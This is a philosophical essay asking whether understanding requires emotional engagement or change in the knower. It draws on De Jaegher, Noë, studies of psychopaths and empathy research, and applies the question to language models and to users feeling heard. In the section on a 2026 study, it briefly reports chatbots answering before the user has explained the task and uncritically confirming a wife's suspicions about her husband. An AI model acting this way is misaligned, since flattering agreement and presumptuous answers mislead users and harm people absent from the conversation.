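De Jaegher (2019), in *Loving and knowing*, goes further and makes loving relationships the model for knowledge in general. She borrows an example from the philosopher Kym Maclaren. A trainer who sees his horse only as a source of money drills it constantly and gives it no time to roam or play. The horse becomes sullen and eventually breaks down. De Jaegher says the trainer has *overdetermined* the horse, because his own interests settled nearly everything about how he saw it. One can also *underdetermine* a thing by engaging with it too little. Knowing something well means "letting it be", which requires continually balancing the two. This balancing changes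 the knower, the known and the relation between them.

De Jaegher applies this to dementia. She says emotional connection is one of the things that last longest, although doctors tell families that people with dementia lose their emotional capacities. Psychologists test these capacities by asking patients to sort photographs of faces into happy, sad, angry and so on, and patients get worse at this. But someone who sits on a park bench with a patient, watching the birds, can tell how the patient is from eye contact and touch, and it is often obvious which carers the patient likes.

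This is a good criticism of the test, since sorting photographs is a poor substitute for responding to a person. But a psychologist could correct the mistake by filming patients with different carers. Somebody has to sit on the bench to be filmed, just as somebody has to run a drug trial, but someone else can draw the conclusion.

The trainer's failure also has two parts. He doesn't know what his horse needs, and he doesn't care. If a vet explained why the horse was breaking down, he might understand the horse much better and still treat it just as badly. De Jaegher would rightly say that he still wasn't letting the horse be, but her complaint would now be about how he treats it. She uses "letting be" as both an ethical and an epistemological term, so it is hard to tell how much of the condition belongs to understanding.

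De Jaegher accepts that we sometimes need to understand things we hate. To get rid of a disease, researchers must study it in depth and open themselves to it, and she counts this as loving in her sense. A virologist who loathes a virus but studies it patiently for thirty years therefore meets her requirement. This result is sensible, but it reduces the requirement to little more than careful attention.

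### Fighting the piano

In De Jaegher's account, whoever or whatever is known changes too. The philosopher Alva Noë makes a similar point about practices and uses it against machines. In his 2024 essay *Rage against the machine*, he writes that computers "don't actually do anything", not even compute.

Noë's main example is the piano. Its makers have already decided which notes are available and how a player must hold her hands. A learner has to submit to this, but she can't do so completely, because it is too hard and she has ideas of her own. He thinks music comes out of this struggle. Speakers likewise follow the rules of a language, but they also change it when they object to one another's words and demand to know what somebody meant. A computer makes moves in games that people have set up. It has no concerns of its own, so it never resists a game or invents a new one.

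This describes traditions better than it describes individual players. Most amateur pianists never change music, yet they still play the piano. Noë can answer that they have at least struggled with music and could rebel against its conventions. But a language model can object to a word, ask what a user meant, or write the rules of a new board game on request, though it won't invent one out of boredom with chess. Given what models can now produce, Noë's argument depends on the claim that they have no concerns, so it needs the same support as Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn.

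### Understanding cruelty and loss

Moral understanding looks like a better case for the view that one must be changed. A man might learn which acts people call cruel and predict their reactions to new ones, yet seem to have missed the point. The argument that he has missed it can be put like this:

1. To understand cruelty fully is to grasp what is bad about it.
2. What is bad about it is a reason not to do it and to stop others from doing it.
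3. A person who grasps that reason as a reason is moved by it, at least a little.
4. So a person who isn't moved at all doesn't fully understand cruelty.

Grief suggests a different argument. After her husband's sudden death, the writer Joan Didion could not give away his shoes, because she thought he would need them if he came back. She knew he was dead and had arranged the funeral. In one sense, though, she hadn't yet understood his death, because many of her expectations and habits still included him. On this account, understanding a loss partly consists in changing those expectations and habits, since nothing further has to happen once they have adjusted. This is perhaps the best example of a constitutive condition in the debate.

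But it doesn't obviously require feeling. Didion's difficulty was that one belief had failed to change her others, and a system without emotions could have that difficulty or not. The argument about cruelty does require being moved, but its third step is doubtful. A severely depressed woman may see exactly why she ought to phone her sister and feel no pull to do it. The sadist is also a problem for the argument, because he is moved by his victim's pain, but in the wrong direction. As Bernard Williams pointed out, a cruel person, unlike a merely brutal one, needs much of the sensitivity to suffering that a sympathetic person has. If we require the sadist to be moved in the *right* direction, we may be describing a good person rather than one who understands.

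### What psychopaths grasp

Psychopaths offer a test because shallow emotions and a lack of remorse are part of the diagnosis. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals about acts that hurt somebody, such as hitting another child, and acts that only break a rule, such as talking in class. Most people say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would then be fine. The psychopaths unexpectedly treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the teacher said, perhaps to show how well they had learned the rules. They were also less likely than the other patients to mention the victim when explaining why an act was wrong.

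Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) asked 109 prisoners to sort the acts and told them how many belonged in each group, which removed the incentive to call everything seriously wrong. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, although some components of the scores did. Many psychopaths therefore seem able to tell which acts are morally wrong. The test can't show whether they see this for themselves or only know what other people would say, because both would produce the same answers. The same doubt would apply to a language model that sorted the acts correctly.

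Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders as they watched films of one hand stroking, hurting or rejecting another. The offenders' brains responded less than those of 26 other men in regions that are active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked the offenders to feel with the people in the films, most of the difference disappeared. If this finding is right, these men could respond to another person's pain to some extent but usually didn't.

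The argument about cruelty therefore gets only limited support. Psychopaths can know that an act is wrong without being much moved by it. Blair's finding about victims suggests that they may also understand less well why it is wrong, which by Hills's standard would be a gap in understanding. But Blair's sample was tiny, and psychopaths may instead understand the reason and not care.

### How involvement misleads

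People who are involved often understand less. Surgeons avoid operating on their own children, and judges withdraw from cases that concern their friends. In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants heard from a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. About three quarters of those who had tried to imagine how she felt chose to move her ahead of children in greater need, compared with about a third of those who had tried to stay objective. The first group may have understood the girl better, but they overlooked the other children.

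Trying to imagine another person's perspective doesn't reliably help one understand them. In 2018 Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments in which they asked some participants to take someone else's perspective during tasks such as predicting a spouse's preferences or telling a real smile from a fake one. This didn't consistently make participants more accurate, and if anything made them slightly less so. Talking to the other person did help. That result supports De Jaegher and Di Paolo's emphasis on interaction over private guesswork, though the obvious explanation is that people who talk get more information.

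Defenders of involvement can say that they never recommended losing oneself in another person. Gadamer thought that time helps readers by removing the prejudices that make contemporary art hard to judge. In *Love In‑Between*, Candiotto and De Jaegher (2021) reject the idea that lovers become one, and argue that distance and silence protect each from being absorbed by the other. This reply is fair, but if engagement includes keeping one's distance when that helps, we need some other way to tell when a person is engaged enough, and the natural test is whether she understands.

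Whether the condition covers every subject depends on what counts as change. Any learning trivially changes the learner, and one training step does the same to a neural network. If the change must reach a person's values, attachments or way of life, the condition is plausible for understanding a bereavement and perhaps cruelty, but not prime numbers. De Jaegher replies that objective knowledge is abstracted from engaged knowledge, which comes first. Children may acquire objective knowledge this way, but it doesn't follow that an adult's grasp of a proof still involves engagement, or that every learner must start as children do.

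### What a conversation changes in a model

In the trivial sense, training changes a language model more thoroughly than reading changes a person, because the model starts with random parameters and everything it can do comes from the data. Its prejudices also come from a tradition, as those of Gadamer's reader do. What happens after training is less clear.

When a user tells a deployed model that her husband has died, the news becomes part of the model's context. If she then asks for help planning a holiday, a good model won't suggest a romantic dinner for two. So the news can affect its later answers, which didn't happen with the shoes. But since the model's parameters don't usually change, the effect ends with the conversation.

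Many systems now have a memory, which typically saves notes about a user and adds them to later contexts. This makes the effect last without changing the model's parameters, much as a diary helps someone who relies on it to remember. Continued training does change the parameters. A company may use conversations for this training, but it decides which ones to include and what the model should learn from them, so the model that talked to the widow cannot choose whether her story changes it.

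Understanding probably doesn't require a lasting change in the person who understands. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He could still follow a conversation and answer sensibly, but he forgot the conversation within minutes. Nobody concluded that he hadn't understood what he heard. He had lived 27 years before the operation, so his case doesn't show that a system could understand without ever having been changed, but a trained model has been changed too, during its training.

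*Incorporating Machine-Others*, a conceptual study from October 2026, argues that conversations with models are not participatory sense-making, because that requires two autonomous agents and a model isn't one. The study proposes the term *susceptive sense-making* for these conversations, in which the human alone takes up and sustains the meaning. Only she has a body, a history and something at stake, and only she is changed by the conversation. She may, for example, lose practice at handling disagreement or pick up the chatbot's vocabulary.

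The study emphasizes chatbots' lack of *friction*. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired, or worry that you can't let it go, whereas a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely. The study also cites research on people's chats with earlier versions of ChatGPT. When a user said she was about to supply files, the model often gave a long answer without waiting for them, and it rarely asked for clarification or checked that it had understood.

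De Jaegher's terms fit these faults. A model that answers before the user has explained the task overdetermines her, while one that agrees with whatever she says contributes too little. But better training could reduce both faults without making the model alive. The study's conclusion that models aren't autonomous rests on the enactive requirement that a system maintain itself. Its examples of poor conversation therefore don't establish that conclusion, and a model that conversed perfectly wouldn't refute it.

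In another of its examples, an unhappy wife describes her husband to ChatGPT, which confirms her suspicions, and she confronts him with a judgment that he had no chance to influence. A human friend who had heard only her side might have confirmed them too. Either one needed to hear from the husband.

### Feeling understood and being understood

Several experiments have tested whether people feel understood by a machine. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) compared AI and human replies to participants who had described a difficult situation in their own lives. Participants felt more heard by the AI's replies, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But they felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), this roughly cancelled out the AI's advantage,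 so people felt equally understood by AI and humans when the replies were accurately labelled.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of labelling replies as human or AI in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. According to the Hebrew University's summary, people rated the same messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed the messages came from a person. Such effects can be modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, a human label raised ratings of empathy by about a quarter of a standard deviation and left ratings of clarity unchanged.

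People also behave as if they want something besides a good reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between two accurately labelled decks of replies, one human and one AI. Across four studies people preferred the human deck, yet when they did pick AI, they rated its replies as better and felt more heard. In the first study the human replies came from five undergraduate assistants writing to imaginary people, a low standard to beat. A later study used replies that others had selected for their quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders, but none of the studies compared AI with a close friend.

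Feeling understood is poor evidence of being understood. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, taken largely from an astrology book, and told each of them it was based on a test they had taken. On average they rated its accuracy at more than 4 out of 5. Similarly, the label in Rubin's studies changed how people felt about a message, but it couldn't change how well the message's author had understood them.

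The preference for human replies may still be reasonable. Someone who tells a friend about her husband's death may want the friend to be sad about it and to still care about it next week. A model's reply, however well written, gives her no good evidence of either, so she has a reason to want a person's company. To find out whether the model understood her, one would check whether it had identified what she felt, which is what Yin's group tested, and then whether it could work out something she hadn't said, such as why she still keeps a cupboard full of his shoes.
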